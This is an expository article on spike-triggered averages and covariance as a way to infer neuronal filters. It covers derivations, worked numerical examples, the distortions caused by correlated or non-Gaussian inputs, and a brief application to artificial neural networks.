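# Spike-Triggered Averages as a Way to Attribute Outputs to Preceding Inputs

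## What a triggered average is and what it can be asked to show

A spike-triggered average (STA) is the mean of a neuron's inputs in the moments before it fires, measured against the mean of those inputs over the whole recording. Neuroscientists use it to find out what a cell responds to. They show a retina a flickering screen, or inject a fluctuating current into a cell, note when the cell fires, and average the input just before each spike. The same method works on any system with a recorded input and a recurring output, including artificial neural networks, and is then called a triggered average.

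People often interpret a spike-triggered average as what made the neuron fire. Whether they are right depends on how the inputs came about and on what they mean by "made".

### How a neuron comes to fire

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through synapses, the contact points between cells. An excitatory input slightly raises the voltage across the cell's membrane, while an inhibitory input lowers it. These effects add up, and when the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond.

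Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, in *Neuronal Dynamics*, take as their starting point a simple version of this process, the leaky integrate-and-fire model. As they set it out under *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, the membrane stores charge like a capacitor and slowly loses it again:

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u-u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $u$ is the voltage, $u_{\text{rest}}$ its resting value, $R$ the resistance of the membrane, $I(t)$ the total input current and $\tau$ the time constant of the leak. For a typical neuron $\tau$ is around 10 milliseconds, so the effect of an input falls to 37 per cent after 10 milliseconds and to 5 per cent after 30. When $u$ reaches the threshold, the model registers a spike, resets the voltage to a lower value and starts summing again. Two inputs that are each too weak to fire the cell can therefore fire it together if they arrive a few milliseconds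 apart, but usually not if they arrive 50 milliseconds apart.

A spike usually results from many inputs that arrive at slightly different times, and other inputs arrive in the same period without contributing. Looking at the inputs before a single spike doesn't separate the two groups, but averaging over many spikes can partly do so, because inputs that arrived by chance tend to cancel out.

### The recipe

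1. Record the input and the spike times together, in short time bins.
2. Choose a window long enough to cover the time over which an input can still affect the cell.
3. Cut out the stretch of input that falls in this window before each spike.
4. Line the stretches up on their spikes and average them bin by bin.
5. Subtract the mean input over the whole recording.

As a formula:

$$\text{STA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{s}(t_n)\;-\;\bar{\mathbf{s}}$$

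$N$ is the number of spikes, $t_n$ is the time of the $n$th spike, $\mathbf{s}(t_n)$ is the list of input values in the window before it, and $\bar{\mathbf{s}}$ is the average of all windows, whether or not a spike followed. Many papers omit $\bar{\mathbf{s}}$ because the experimenter has already set the mean input to zero. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, writes the first term as a weighted sum, $\sum_t \mathbf{s}_t f_t / \sum_t f_t$, where $f_t$ is the number of spikes in bin $t$. The two forms are equivalent because a window followed by two spikes counts twice in both.

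In a made-up example, a neuron with one input fires four spikes, and the window is three one-millisecond bins long. The input averages 2 over the whole recording.

| | 3 ms before | 2 ms before | 1 ms before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Spike 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Spike 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Spike 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean of the four | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Mean of the recording | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **STA** | **0** | **1** | **3** |

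Before a spike, then, the input tends to climb above its usual level, most of all in the last millisecond.

Real windows are larger, since most experiments vary many inputs at once. *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli* (Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues, 2004) gives a worked example in which the stimulus has eight values at each time step (say, the brightness of eight bars) and the window covers six steps, which makes 48 numbers per spike. The window ends three steps before the spike to allow for the time the signal takes to reach the cell.

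Chichilnisky applied the method to ganglion cells from monkey retinas, the cells that carry the eye's output to the brain, while a screen of small squares flickered at random in red, green and blue. The average was a sequence of frames. For one cell, the frame 45 milliseconds before the spike had a bright patch with a faint darker ring around it. The pattern faded to nothing at about 200 milliseconds before the spike, so light older than that had no visible relation to the cell's spikes.

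### Baseline, number of spikes and control averages

Without the subtraction, the toy average would be 2, 3, 5, and the 2 in the earliest bin would look like a contribution to the spike, even though it is only the background level, which is also present before silences. Simoncelli and colleagues also describe this step geometrically, with each window as a point in a space that has one axis per input value. All the windows in the recording form a cloud, the windows before spikes form a smaller cloud within it, and the STA is the arrow from the centre of the large cloud to the centre of the small one.

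Four spikes are far too few for a reliable STA. The first two alone give −0.5, 1.5, 3.5, and the last two give 0.5, 0.5, 2.5. Both averages peak in the last bin, but they differ in sign in the earliest bin.

Chance deviations of this kind shrink with the square root of the number of spikes. In *Contributions of the Input Signal and Prior Activation History*, Powers, Dai and colleagues injected noisy current into motoneurones from the rat brainstem and drew 98 per cent confidence limits at $\pm 2.326\,\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $N$ is the number of spikes. Their $\sigma$ was about 0.25 nanoamperes, so the limits lie about 0.06 nanoamperes on either side of the baseline for 100 spikes and about 0.02 for 1,000. If the toy input had a standard deviation of 1.5, its limits would be ±1.7, and only the 3, not the 1, would fall outside them.

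Powers and colleagues extended their window to 20 milliseconds after the spike, which provides a check. Current injected after a spike can't have helped cause it, so that part of the average should be flat, except in the first millisecond or so, because the noise itself was smooth over that interval.

Larger windows need more spikes. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues report that the error in the direction of the estimate grows as $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the window and $N$ is the number of spikes, so halving the error takes four times as many spikes. They also cite a rule of thumb from recordings in the primary visual cortex of at least 100 spikes per value. By that rule, the 48-number window needs 4,800 spikes. Chichilnisky's example of a modest colour display, with 256 pixels, three colours and 15 time bins, has 11,520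 values and would need more than a million. The rule comes from a fuller analysis that uses variances as well as means, and the STA alone probably needs fewer spikes, but the number required is still a reason to use coarse pixels and short windows.

A control average serves the same purpose as the confidence limits but requires fewer assumptions. The simplest kind averages windows of the same length cut at random times, and a genuine STA should differ from it. Schwartz and colleagues instead shift the whole spike train by a random amount relative to the stimulus and recompute the STA, repeating this 1,000 times. Shifting preserves the bursts and gaps in the spike train and breaks only its link to the input. They accept the true STA if it is larger than, for instance, 95 per cent of the shifted ones.

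These tests guard only against chance, so an input that is merely correlated with the real cause will pass them all.

### Pattern, filter and intervention

Suppose a kitchen has a smoke alarm, and someone logs the state of the room every minute. The cook likes music, so the radio is on in 80 per cent of the minutes just before an alarm and in 20 per cent of all minutes. The triggered average for the radio is the difference, 0.6. This is large, and with enough alarms it will be far outside the range expected by chance. It accurately describes this kitchen's *pattern*, which is how the inputs differ, on average, when the output occurs.

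Sound has no effect on the alarm, though, because its sensor reacts to particles in the air. A unit's *filter* is the set of weights it applies to its inputs to produce its output. The alarm's filter has a positive weight on smoke and a weight of zero on the radio.

What would change the output is a separate question, and answering it takes an *intervention*, which means setting an input from outside instead of only observing it. Switching off the radio would not stop the alarm. Switching off the oven early enough would keep the alarm from sounding, because the oven makes the smoke, even though the oven has no weight in the alarm's filter. Smoke carries all the weight, but if it is ten times over the threshold, the alarm will still sound after the smoke is halved. Knowing the filter helps to predict the effect of an intervention, but one also needs to know the threshold and what else changes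 when an input changes.

The filter of an integrate-and-fire neuron has a known formula. Current that arrived $s$ milliseconds ago is weighted in proportion to $e^{-s/\tau}$, so older current counts less. For a real cell the weights aren't known in advance, and researchers hope to estimate them from the spike-triggered average.

Researchers move rather freely between these readings. Chichilnisky describes the STA as indicating "what stimulus, on average, caused the cell to spike". Paninski (2006), in *The Spike-Triggered Average of the Integrate-and-Fire Cell*, more cautiously adds "in a sense" to a similar phrase. The causal wording is mostly fair in Chichilnisky's setting. The experimenter drew every input at random, so no hidden factor made one square on the screen brighten whenever another did.

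That kind of stimulus is *white noise*: random input whose values are uncorrelated across channels and over time. A bright square gives no hint about its neighbour, or about itself one frame later. One can check this in the *covariance matrix*, a table of how strongly each pair of values in the window varies together:

$$C_{ij} = \big\langle (s_i-\bar{s}_i)(s_j-\bar{s}_j) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over all windows. The diagonal entries are the variances of the single values, and for white noise all other entries are zero. In the kitchen example, the entry for radio and smoke is positive, which is why the radio appears in the average. If the input is white noise and some further conditions hold, the STA is proportional to the filter, but with correlated inputs it is generally a mixture of the filter and the correlations.

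Even with a white noise stimulus, it can be unclear what an STA represents. *What causes a neuron to spike?* (Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, 2003) examines how the features that white noise analysis extracts relate to the computation the neuron actually performs. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron that passes its input through two filters, sets negative results to zero, squares the rest and adds them. The STA was an average of the two filters and matched neither. They warn against interpreting recovered filters as literal mechanisms in the cell, since many different sets of filters would produce the same responses.

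An STA describes a class of outputs, so strictly it doesn't explain any particular spike. The inputs before a given spike can differ from the average. Before spike 3 in the table, for example, the input two milliseconds back was 1, below its usual level, although the STA is positive there. Suppose the toy neuron's filter really were 0, 1, 3. The inputs before spike 3 deviated from the mean by 1, −1 and 3, so after weighting they contributed 0, −1 and 9. The input in the last millisecond drove the spike, and the input a millisecond earlier worked slightly against it. Working this out requires the filter and the inputs before that particular spike, and the STA contains neither.

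The average of a mixed class can even resemble none of its members. Schwartz and colleagues also simulated a visual neuron that responds equally to a stimulus and to its exact opposite, with light and dark swapped. The neuron fired 4,298 times in response to 50,000 stimuli, and its STA was close to zero.

### Where the method came from, and how it carries over to a model

De Boer and Kuyper published the technique in 1968 as "triggered correlation", in a study of hearing that used noise as the stimulus. It became better known as reverse correlation because the analysis runs backwards from response to stimulus. In 1976 Bryant and Segundo injected current instead of using an outside stimulus, and averaged the current that preceded each spike. Powers and colleagues took their confidence limits from that 1976 paper. The mathematics goes back further, to Norbert Wiener and Vito Volterra, who expanded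 the response of a nonlinear system into a series of terms. The STA estimates the first, linear term. Simoncelli and colleagues attributed the method's later revival partly to computers that could generate random stimuli in real time and do the statistical calculations.

The same operation can be applied to a model by picking an output, collecting the inputs or internal quantities that preceded each occurrence, averaging them, and subtracting the overall mean. Cresswell-Clay, Crock and colleagues (2018), in *A Compartmental Model to Investigate Local and Global Ca2+ Dynamics in Astrocytes*, did this with a simulated astrocyte, a support cell of the brain that has surges of calcium where a neuron has electrical spikes. They used a surge in the cell body as the trigger and averaged the calcium level in one of the cell's branches over the 50 time units before it, with windows cut at random times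 as the control. When they made the inputs to the branches more correlated, the peak in the average grew sharper and moved closer to the surge. They also intervened on the model by setting the flow of calcium between the branches and the cell body to zero, and the cell body then never surged.

In an artificial neural network, the trigger might be an image classifier's answer "dog" or a particular word from a language model. One can average the inputs or the activations, which are the numbers that units inside the network compute on the way to the output. "Preceding" may then mean earlier in the computation instead of earlier in time, since an image classifier receives all its pixels at once. The inputs are seldom like white noise. Photographs and sentences are full of correlations, so there is no reason to expect the average to match the filter. But anyone with a copy of the network can read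 its weights and set any activation by hand, which a physiologist can rarely do with a living cell.

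## Why the average recovers a neuron's filter under white noise

To recover a neuron's filter from a spike-triggered average, one has to assume something about how the cell turns its input into spikes, and the usual assumption is the linear-nonlinear model. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of input values in the window, each with its mean subtracted, and let $\mathbf{w}$ be the filter. The model neuron multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, which gives a single number, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. A function $g$ then converts this number into the probability of a spike:

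$$P(\text{spike}\mid\mathbf{x}) = g(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

The function $g$ can have almost any shape. For a sharp threshold it is a step from 0 to 1, and for a cell with a maximum firing rate it levels off. Two quite different windows have the same chance of producing a spike if their weighted sums are equal. The model leaves out the cell's recent spikes, although a real neuron can't fire again immediately after one.

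Without an assumption like this, an experimenter would have to measure the firing rate separately for every combination of inputs. Even sorting each of 48 values into only "high" and "low" gives about 280 trillion combinations. As Simoncelli and colleagues point out, the model reduces this space to a single axis. The experimenter then has to find the direction of that axis, which is the direction of $\mathbf{w}$, and measure how the firing rate varies along it.

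### The derivation

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $C$. In a long recording, the STA approaches the average of all windows, weighted by how likely each one is to produce a spike:

$$\text{STA} = \frac{E[\mathbf{x}\,g(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})]}{E[g(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})]}$$

Here $E$ stands for the mean over all windows. Write $u$ for the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ and $\sigma_u^2$ for its variance.

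1. The covariance of the inputs with $u$ is $E[\mathbf{x}u] = C\mathbf{w}$.
2. Split each window into a part that follows $u$ and a remainder: $\mathbf{x} = \dfrac{C\mathbf{w}}{\sigma_u^2}\,u + \mathbf{r}$. The remainder $\mathbf{r}$ is uncorrelated with $u$, and for Gaussian variables this makes it independent of $u$.
3. Spikes depend only on $u$, so $\mathbf{r}$ has the same distribution before spikes as at any other time, and it averages to zero. This leaves $E[\mathbf{x}\,g(u)] = \dfrac{C\mathbf{w}}{\sigma_u^2}\,E[u\,g(u)]$.
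4. For a Gaussian $u$, integration by parts gives $E[u\,g(u)] = \sigma_u^2\,E[g'(u)]$, where $g'$ is the slope of $g$.

Putting these together:

$$\text{STA} = C\mathbf{w}\;\frac{E[g'(u)]}{E[g(u)]}$$

Because the fraction is a single number, it sets the length and sign of the average but does not affect the relative sizes of the entries. A step function has no ordinary slope at its threshold, but one can stop at the third line and use $E[u\,g(u)]/\sigma_u^2$ instead. Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, traces results of this kind to a 1952 report by Julian Bussgang on distorted Gaussian signals.

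If the input is white noise in which every value has variance 1, $C$ is the identity matrix and $C\mathbf{w}$ is $\mathbf{w}$, so the average points along the filter. With correlated inputs, $C$ mixes the filter's weights, and the average generally points in a different direction.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, both Gaussian with variance 1, and the filter (0.8, 0.6). It fires whenever $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$ exceeds 1, which happens in 16 per cent of time bins. The weighted sum averages 1.525 in those bins, so the STA is (1.22, 0.92). Raising the threshold to 2 reduces firing to 2.3 per cent of bins and lengthens the STA to (1.90, 1.42). In both cases, the two entries of the STA have the same 4 to 3 ratio as those of the filter.

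### What spherical symmetry adds

The derivation above requires Gaussian input, but Chichilnisky proves the white noise result under the weaker condition that the distribution of windows is spherically symmetric, meaning that any two windows with the same vector length are equally likely. Gaussian white noise meets this condition, and so do windows drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere.

The proof pairs each window $\mathbf{x}$ with its mirror image $\mathbf{x}^*$ across the line along $\mathbf{w}$. The two have the same length, so they occur equally often. They also have the same weighted sum, so they produce spikes equally often. When they are added, their components perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$ cancel, leaving only a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$. The average consists of such pairs, so it also lies along $\mathbf{w}$.

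White noise can lack this symmetry, because uncorrelated values need not be spherically distributed. Suppose that each input of the two-input unit is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, but there are only four possible windows, with weighted sums of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. With the threshold at 1, the unit fires only to (1, 1), so the STA is (1, 1) and the weights appear equal. In sparse noise, only one input at a time differs from zero. If that input is +1 or −1 and the threshold is 0.7, the unit fires only to (1, 0), and the second input seems to have no weight. More data would not correct either result. Simoncelli and colleagues found the same biases in simulations with a smooth $g$. Sparse noise shifted the STA towards an axis of the input space, and evenly distributed noise shifted it towards a corner.

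Paninski proved that for every input distribution that isn't spherically symmetric, there is some $g$ for which the STA stays wrong even with infinite data. But Chichilnisky notes that the STA is still proportional to the filter if the response is exactly linear, or if it is linear above zero and zero below it. With the coin-toss input, a unit of the second kind fires to (1, 1) and (1, −1) at rates proportional to 1.4 and 0.2. Its STA is (1, 0.75), which has the correct ratio.

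Many laboratories use black-and-white noise instead of Gaussian noise because its higher contrast produces more spikes. Chichilnisky defends this by arguing that light receptors respond slowly compared with the flicker, so the cell effectively receives sums of many frames, which are close to Gaussian. This is plausible for a fast flicker but depends on the cell, so Schwartz and colleagues advise checking the result against Gaussian noise on the same neuron.

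### Completing the model and testing it

The STA gives the direction of the filter but not its scale. Doubling $\mathbf{w}$ and halving the sensitivity of $g$ would leave every prediction unchanged, so one can use the STA itself as the filter. To find $g$, Chichilnisky computes the weighted sum for every time bin, groups bins with similar sums, and averages the spike counts in each group. Using separate parts of the recording to estimate the filter and $g$ is sometimes important, because chance features of the data would otherwise affect both.

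For the great majority of several hundred retinal cells from monkeys and salamanders, $g$ was clearly curved, so a purely linear model would have failed. Chichilnisky then tested the full model on a new stretch of noise, shown to the cells repeatedly. For one monkey cell, the model predicted the spike counts on the tenth showing with an error of 0.384 spikes per 15-millisecond bin, compared with 0.382 when the prediction was the average of the cell's own responses to the first nine showings. For a second cell, the model's error was 0.499, somewhat worse than the 0.465 from averaging many repeats. Results from 25 monkey cells and 12 salamander cells were generally similar.

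This is good evidence that the recovered filter describes what these cells compute, at least for this kind of stimulus. The new stretch was also random flicker, so the test doesn't show how well the model would predict responses to a very different stimulus, such as a natural scene.

### How the error shrinks

With a limited number of spikes, the STA misses the true direction by some angle. Chance deviations of about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, the same as those behind the confidence limits, occur along each of the $d-1$ directions at right angles to the filter, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one input and $d$ is the number of input values. Let $m$ be the length of the true STA. Paninski's result for the typical angle, in radians, is then

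$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma}{m}\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

For the two-input unit with a threshold of 1, $m$ is 1.525, and 100 spikes give an error of about 4 degrees. If the unit had 48 inputs and the same $m$, 100 spikes would give an error of roughly 25 degrees, and reducing the error below 3 degrees would take about 10,000 spikes.

The length $m$ measures how strongly the input before spikes differs from the usual input. Raising the threshold increases $m$, which makes each spike more informative, but the cell fires less often. When the threshold of the two-input unit rises from 1 to 2, $m$ grows by about half and the number of spikes falls to a seventh, so for a recording of fixed length the error becomes 1.7 times as large.

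The STA doesn't always make the best use of the data either. Paninski compared it with a method that searches for the direction along which the firing rate varies most. Even with Gaussian white noise and a step-shaped $g$, the conditions that suit the STA best, the search had a slightly smaller error.

### When the average is zero

Now let the two-input unit fire whenever the weighted sum is above 1 or below −1. Half of its spikes follow windows that average about (1.22, 0.92) and half follow windows that average about (−1.22, −0.92), so the STA is (0, 0). In the formula, $g$ is symmetric, so its slope at $-u$ is the opposite of its slope at $u$ and $E[g']$ is zero. A flat STA doesn't prove that the input has no effect, because the input determines every spike of this unit and the STA is still the same as for a unit that fires at random.

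Complex cells in the primary visual cortex come close to this case. The standard "energy" model of such a cell passes the image through two filters, squares both results and adds them, so a pattern and its negative produce the same response. Schwartz and colleagues used this model for the simulated neuron whose STA was close to zero.

Partial symmetry also makes the filter harder to estimate. Suppose the unit always fires when the sum is above 1, and half the time when it is below −1. The STA still points in the right direction, but $m$ falls from 1.525 to 0.51, so the same accuracy requires nine times as many spikes.

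### When the average is a blend

A different problem arises when either of two separate events can fire a unit. Suppose the unit fires if $x_1$ or $x_2$ exceeds 2, again with Gaussian white noise of variance 1. In a typical window before a spike, one input is around 2.4 and the other is near zero. The STA is (1.17, 1.17). The unit would not fire at those values, so it would be wrong to infer from the STA that it responds when both inputs are moderately high.

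This unit doesn't fit the model with one filter, because no single weighted sum determines whether it fires. It needs two filters, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a $g$ that takes both weighted sums as input. The STA of such a unit is a weighted mixture of its filters. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a visual neuron with four filters, each for a bar at a different angle, and the STA was a spot with a surround and no orientation. Five overlapping filters, with a broad surround subtracted from their output, gave an STA with the typical profile of a retinal ganglion cell. So a bright patch with a darker ring, like the one in Chichilnisky's recordings, could come from one filter or from several, and we can't tell which from the STA alone.

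### Spike-triggered covariance

In both failures, the inputs before spikes still differ from the usual inputs, but some of the difference lies in their spread instead of their mean. Spike-triggered covariance measures this spread. The steps are:

1. Collect the windows before spikes and subtract the STA from each.
2. Compute their covariance matrix, $C_{\text{spike}}$.
3. Subtract the covariance matrix of all windows: $\Delta C = C_{\text{spike}} - C$.
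4. Find the eigenvectors of $\Delta C$. These are directions at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalue that belongs to each one is the change in variance along it.
5. Keep the directions whose eigenvalues differ from zero by more than chance would explain.

For the unit that fires when the weighted sum is above 1 or below −1, the variance along the filter rises from 1 to 2.525 before spikes. At right angles to the filter it stays at 1. The change in covariance is

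$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.976 & 0.732 \\ 0.732 & 0.549 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by (0.8, 0.6) gives (1.22, 0.92), which is 1.525 times the original vector, so (0.8, 0.6) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.525. Multiplying by (−0.6, 0.8) gives zero, so nothing changes along that direction. The analysis recovers the filter that the average missed, except for its sign, which is arbitrary for a symmetric unit.

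The sign of an eigenvalue needs some care. Here are three units with the same filter and different rules for firing:

| The unit fires when the weighted sum is | STA | Variance along the filter before spikes | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1 | (1.22, 0.92) | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| above 1 or below −1 | (0, 0) | 2.53 | +1.53 |
| between −1 and 1 | (0, 0) | 0.29 | −0.71 |

Simoncelli and colleagues read an increase in variance as a sign of excitation and a decrease as a sign of suppression, provided the mean doesn't change. Without that condition, a decrease can be mistaken for suppression. The units in the first and last rows both have a negative eigenvalue. In the last row, a strong signal along the filter in either direction prevents spikes. In the first row, a strong positive signal makes the unit fire, and the variance is low only because all the windows before spikes lie beyond the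 threshold, where they are bunched together. To avoid this mistake, Schwartz and colleagues remove the part of every window that lies along the STA before they look for further directions.

With more inputs, the useful directions must stand out from many irrelevant ones. *What causes a neuron to spike?* explains that if the input is Gaussian and the firing depends on $K$ filters, then in principle exactly $K$ eigenvalues of $\Delta C$ differ from zero. In real data, the other eigenvalues scatter around zero by chance. When Schwartz and colleagues applied the method to their simulated complex cell with 48 inputs, two eigenvalues were far larger than the rest, and their directions corresponded to the two filters. Recordings from the visual cortex of cats and monkeys have yielded similar pairs.

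To decide how many eigenvalues to keep, they randomly shift the spike train, as in their test for the STA, and record the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If any eigenvalue from the unshifted data lies outside this range, they accept the most extreme one, remove its direction from the data and repeat the test on what is left. In one example the procedure stopped after four directions.

The method finds the space that the filters span, but not the filters themselves. For the unit that fires when either input exceeds 2, the eigenvectors lie along (1, 1), with an eigenvalue of −0.47, and along (1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 2.41, whereas the true filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the unit had 46 further inputs with zero weight, the analysis would correctly identify the first two as the only ones that matter, but would still combine them wrongly. Plotting the windows before spikes in the plane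 of those two inputs reveals the two separate causes as two clusters, one far out along each axis. This works well for two directions. With more than two, there are rarely enough spikes to sample the space adequately, and one has to assume something about the form of $g$.

Paninski showed that covariance analysis is certain to work only if the input is Gaussian, while the STA needs only spherical symmetry. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, illustrate the reason with windows that all lie on a ring, where the larger one input is in magnitude, the smaller the other must be. If a unit fires only when $x_1$ is large, in either direction, the variance of $x_2$ falls before spikes even though $x_2$ has no weight. In the worst case, which Paninski worked out with Schwartz, the method returns a direction at right angles to the true filter. In a simulation by Schwartz and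 colleagues with black-and-white noise, four directions appeared suppressive although the model had only two.

Samengo and Gollisch found a way around this for input that is spherical but not Gaussian. The variance changes by the same amount in all irrelevant directions, so with enough inputs, one can identify the relevant directions by their deviation from this common value. For other distributions, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004), in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, search for the directions that carry the most information about when spikes occur, instead of using means and variances. Correlated Gaussian input raises separate difficulties. Aljadeff, Segev and colleagues (2013), in *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli*, observe that most earlier studies had used spike-triggered covariance only where correlations were weak.

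## How correlation between inputs distorts the average

With correlated Gaussian inputs, the STA is proportional to $C\mathbf{w}$, the covariance matrix times the filter, instead of the filter alone. Even with only two inputs, the STA can misrepresent which inputs matter and the direction of their effects.

### Two correlated inputs

Let both inputs have variance 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Then

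$$C\mathbf{w} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} w_1 + \rho w_2 \\ \rho w_1 + w_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry is the input's own weight plus $\rho$ times the weight of the other input.

| Filter | Correlation | Average (up to a constant) | How the second input appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | (1, 0.9) | almost as important as the first |
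| (1, −0.5) | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.3) | excitatory |
| (1, −0.8) | 0.8 | (0.36, 0) | irrelevant |

In the first row, the second input has no effect on spiking, yet its average is 90 per cent of the first input's. It is high before spikes only because it is correlated with the first input, which is high then.

The second row is worse, because the average gives the second input the wrong sign. Raising the second input while holding the first fixed makes a spike less likely, but the second input is rarely high on its own. When it is high, the first input usually is too, and the excitation outweighs the inhibition. In the third row the two effects cancel exactly, so the second input disappears from the average even though it is four fifths as strong as the first. At a weight of −0.9 it would reappear with the correct sign, but at about a third of the first input's size instead of nine tenths.

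With more than two inputs, an input with no weight can even have the largest average, and so rank first. Suppose ten uncorrelated inputs each have a weight of 1, and an eleventh has a weight of zero but a correlation of 0.3 with each of the ten. Each of the ten adds 0.3 to the eleventh's average, which makes it three times as large as any of theirs. This could easily happen in a brain, where the eleventh input might be a neighbouring cell that adds up the same ten signals.

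### Photographs, speech and retinas

Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so the average at each pixel partly reflects the neuron's response to the pixels around it. Sharpee and colleagues showed 30-by-30-pixel patches of photographs to a simulated visual neuron with a known filter, and the STA was a broadened version of that filter. They also played recordings of English and Russian prose to a simulated auditory neuron. The neuron's filter stayed the same, but the two languages gave different STAs because their sounds have different correlations, and neither STA matched the filter.

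So a change in the STA between two conditions doesn't prove that the neuron has changed. Correlation can also hide a real change. Simmons, Prentice and colleagues (2013), in *Transformation of stimulus correlations by the retina*, recorded from guinea pig retinas while the screen alternated every ten minutes between white noise and a stimulus with correlations in space and time. They expected the correlations to blur the STA artificially, so they estimated the filters by fitting a linear-nonlinear model directly to the spikes. With the correlated stimuli, the cells' filters became faster, and the inhibitory surrounds tended to become stronger. Positive correlation would have had the opposite effects on a plain average, stretching the response in time and weakening a negative surround next to a positive centre, just as it weakened the inhibitory input in the table.

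Natural stimuli also lack spherical symmetry (Lesica, Ishii and colleagues, 2008, *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*), so $C\mathbf{w}$ only approximates the spike-triggered average for such stimuli.

### Smearing over time

The values in a window can also be successive values of a single input. Their covariance is then the input's autocorrelation, which measures how closely the input resembles itself a little earlier or later.

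Take a unit that responds only to the present instant. Let the autocorrelation of its input fall off exponentially, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The filter has a single nonzero weight, at time zero, so the average is simply a copy of the autocorrelation:

$$\text{STA}(t) \propto e^{-|t|/20}$$

Here $t$ is the time from the spike in milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds before the spike, the average is still 37 per cent of its peak, so the unit appears to have a memory although it has none.

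Another unit sums its input with a leak of 10 milliseconds, like the integrate-and-fire neuron, but has no reset, so the linear-nonlinear model applies to it. The table compares the two units, with all values given as percentages of the peak.

| Time | Instant unit: filter | Instant unit: average | Leaky unit: filter | Leaky unit: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms before | 0 | 14 | 2 | 33 |
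| 20 ms before | 0 | 37 | 14 | 74 |
| 10 ms before | 0 | 61 | 37 | 96 |
| At the spike | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| 10 ms after | 0 | 61 | 0 | 54 |
| 20 ms after | 0 | 37 | 0 | 33 |

The leaky unit gives the most weight to the newest input, but its average peaks about 6 milliseconds before the spike. An input at that moment has correlated neighbours before and after it that also helped to fire the unit, while the newest input has such neighbours only before it. A physiologist could mistake this peak for evidence of a delay, such as the time a signal takes to travel to the cell.

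### The average after the spike

The last two rows of the table show values that can't reflect a causal effect on the spike. *A computational investigation of the relationships between single-neuron and network dynamics* (2017) explains that a neuron's response can't depend on future stimuli, so the average should be zero after the spike unless the stimulus has temporal autocorrelation. Extending the window past the spike is therefore an easy way to test for this correlation. If the average stays away from the baseline for 20 milliseconds after the spike, correlation has probably spread out the part before the spike over a similar time.

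Whether an input is white noise can depend on how one describes it. In *Computations underlying Drosophila photo-taxis, odor-taxis, and multi-sensory integration*, Gepner, Mihovilovic Skanata and colleagues (2015) studied when fruit fly larvae decide to turn. Larvae respond more to changes in light than to its level, so the team averaged the changes before each turn. If they had drawn a new random light level at every step, the levels would have been white noise but the changes would not. A high level tends to be followed by a lower one, so successive changes would have had a correlation of −0.5. Larvae that turned when the light rose would then have seemed to turn just before it fell. The team instead made the light level follow a random walk, so that the changes were independent. They found that changes over roughly the last 2.5 seconds affected the decision to turn.

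A flat average after the spike does not rule out correlation between inputs, because inputs can be correlated with each other at every instant without being correlated over time. Simmons and colleagues used such a stimulus, a screen that flickered as a whole from one random brightness to the next. All the pixels had the same brightness at any moment, so they must all have the same average, whichever ones the cell responds to. The average after the spike would still be flat.

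The average may also be raised after the spike because the spike changed the input, rather than because the input is autocorrelated. A larva in a natural patch of light and shade changes the light it receives by turning. In a brain, a neuron's spikes can travel round a loop and return as input. *Is the cortical dynamics ergodic?* (Tixidre, Mongillo and Torcini, 2025) simulated 4,000 inhibitory neurons with a constant excitatory drive. When two neurons inhibit each other, a spike in the first makes the second less likely to fire for a while. The first neuron then receives less inhibition, so its net input rises.

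When the network had no more of these two-way connections than chance would produce, the average input returned to baseline immediately after the spike and looked the same as the average for a single neuron driven by white noise. With about 1.4 times as many, it stayed above baseline for about 20 milliseconds, roughly as it would with the autocorrelated input in the table. Tixidre and colleagues measured the feedback by the area under this part of the average, with the input in units of the threshold. The area was 0.1 milliseconds in the random network, 6 milliseconds with about 1.4 times as many two-way connections as chance, and 24 milliseconds with about 1.9 times as many.

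Some researchers are mainly interested in this second half. Smith, Abolfath-Beygi and colleagues (2024), in *A Stochastic Dynamic Operator Framework That Improves the Precision of Analysis*, looked at muscle activity around the spikes of neurons in the frog's spinal cord. They point out that the average is compatible with different causal models, in which the signal affects the spike, the spike affects the signal, or both.

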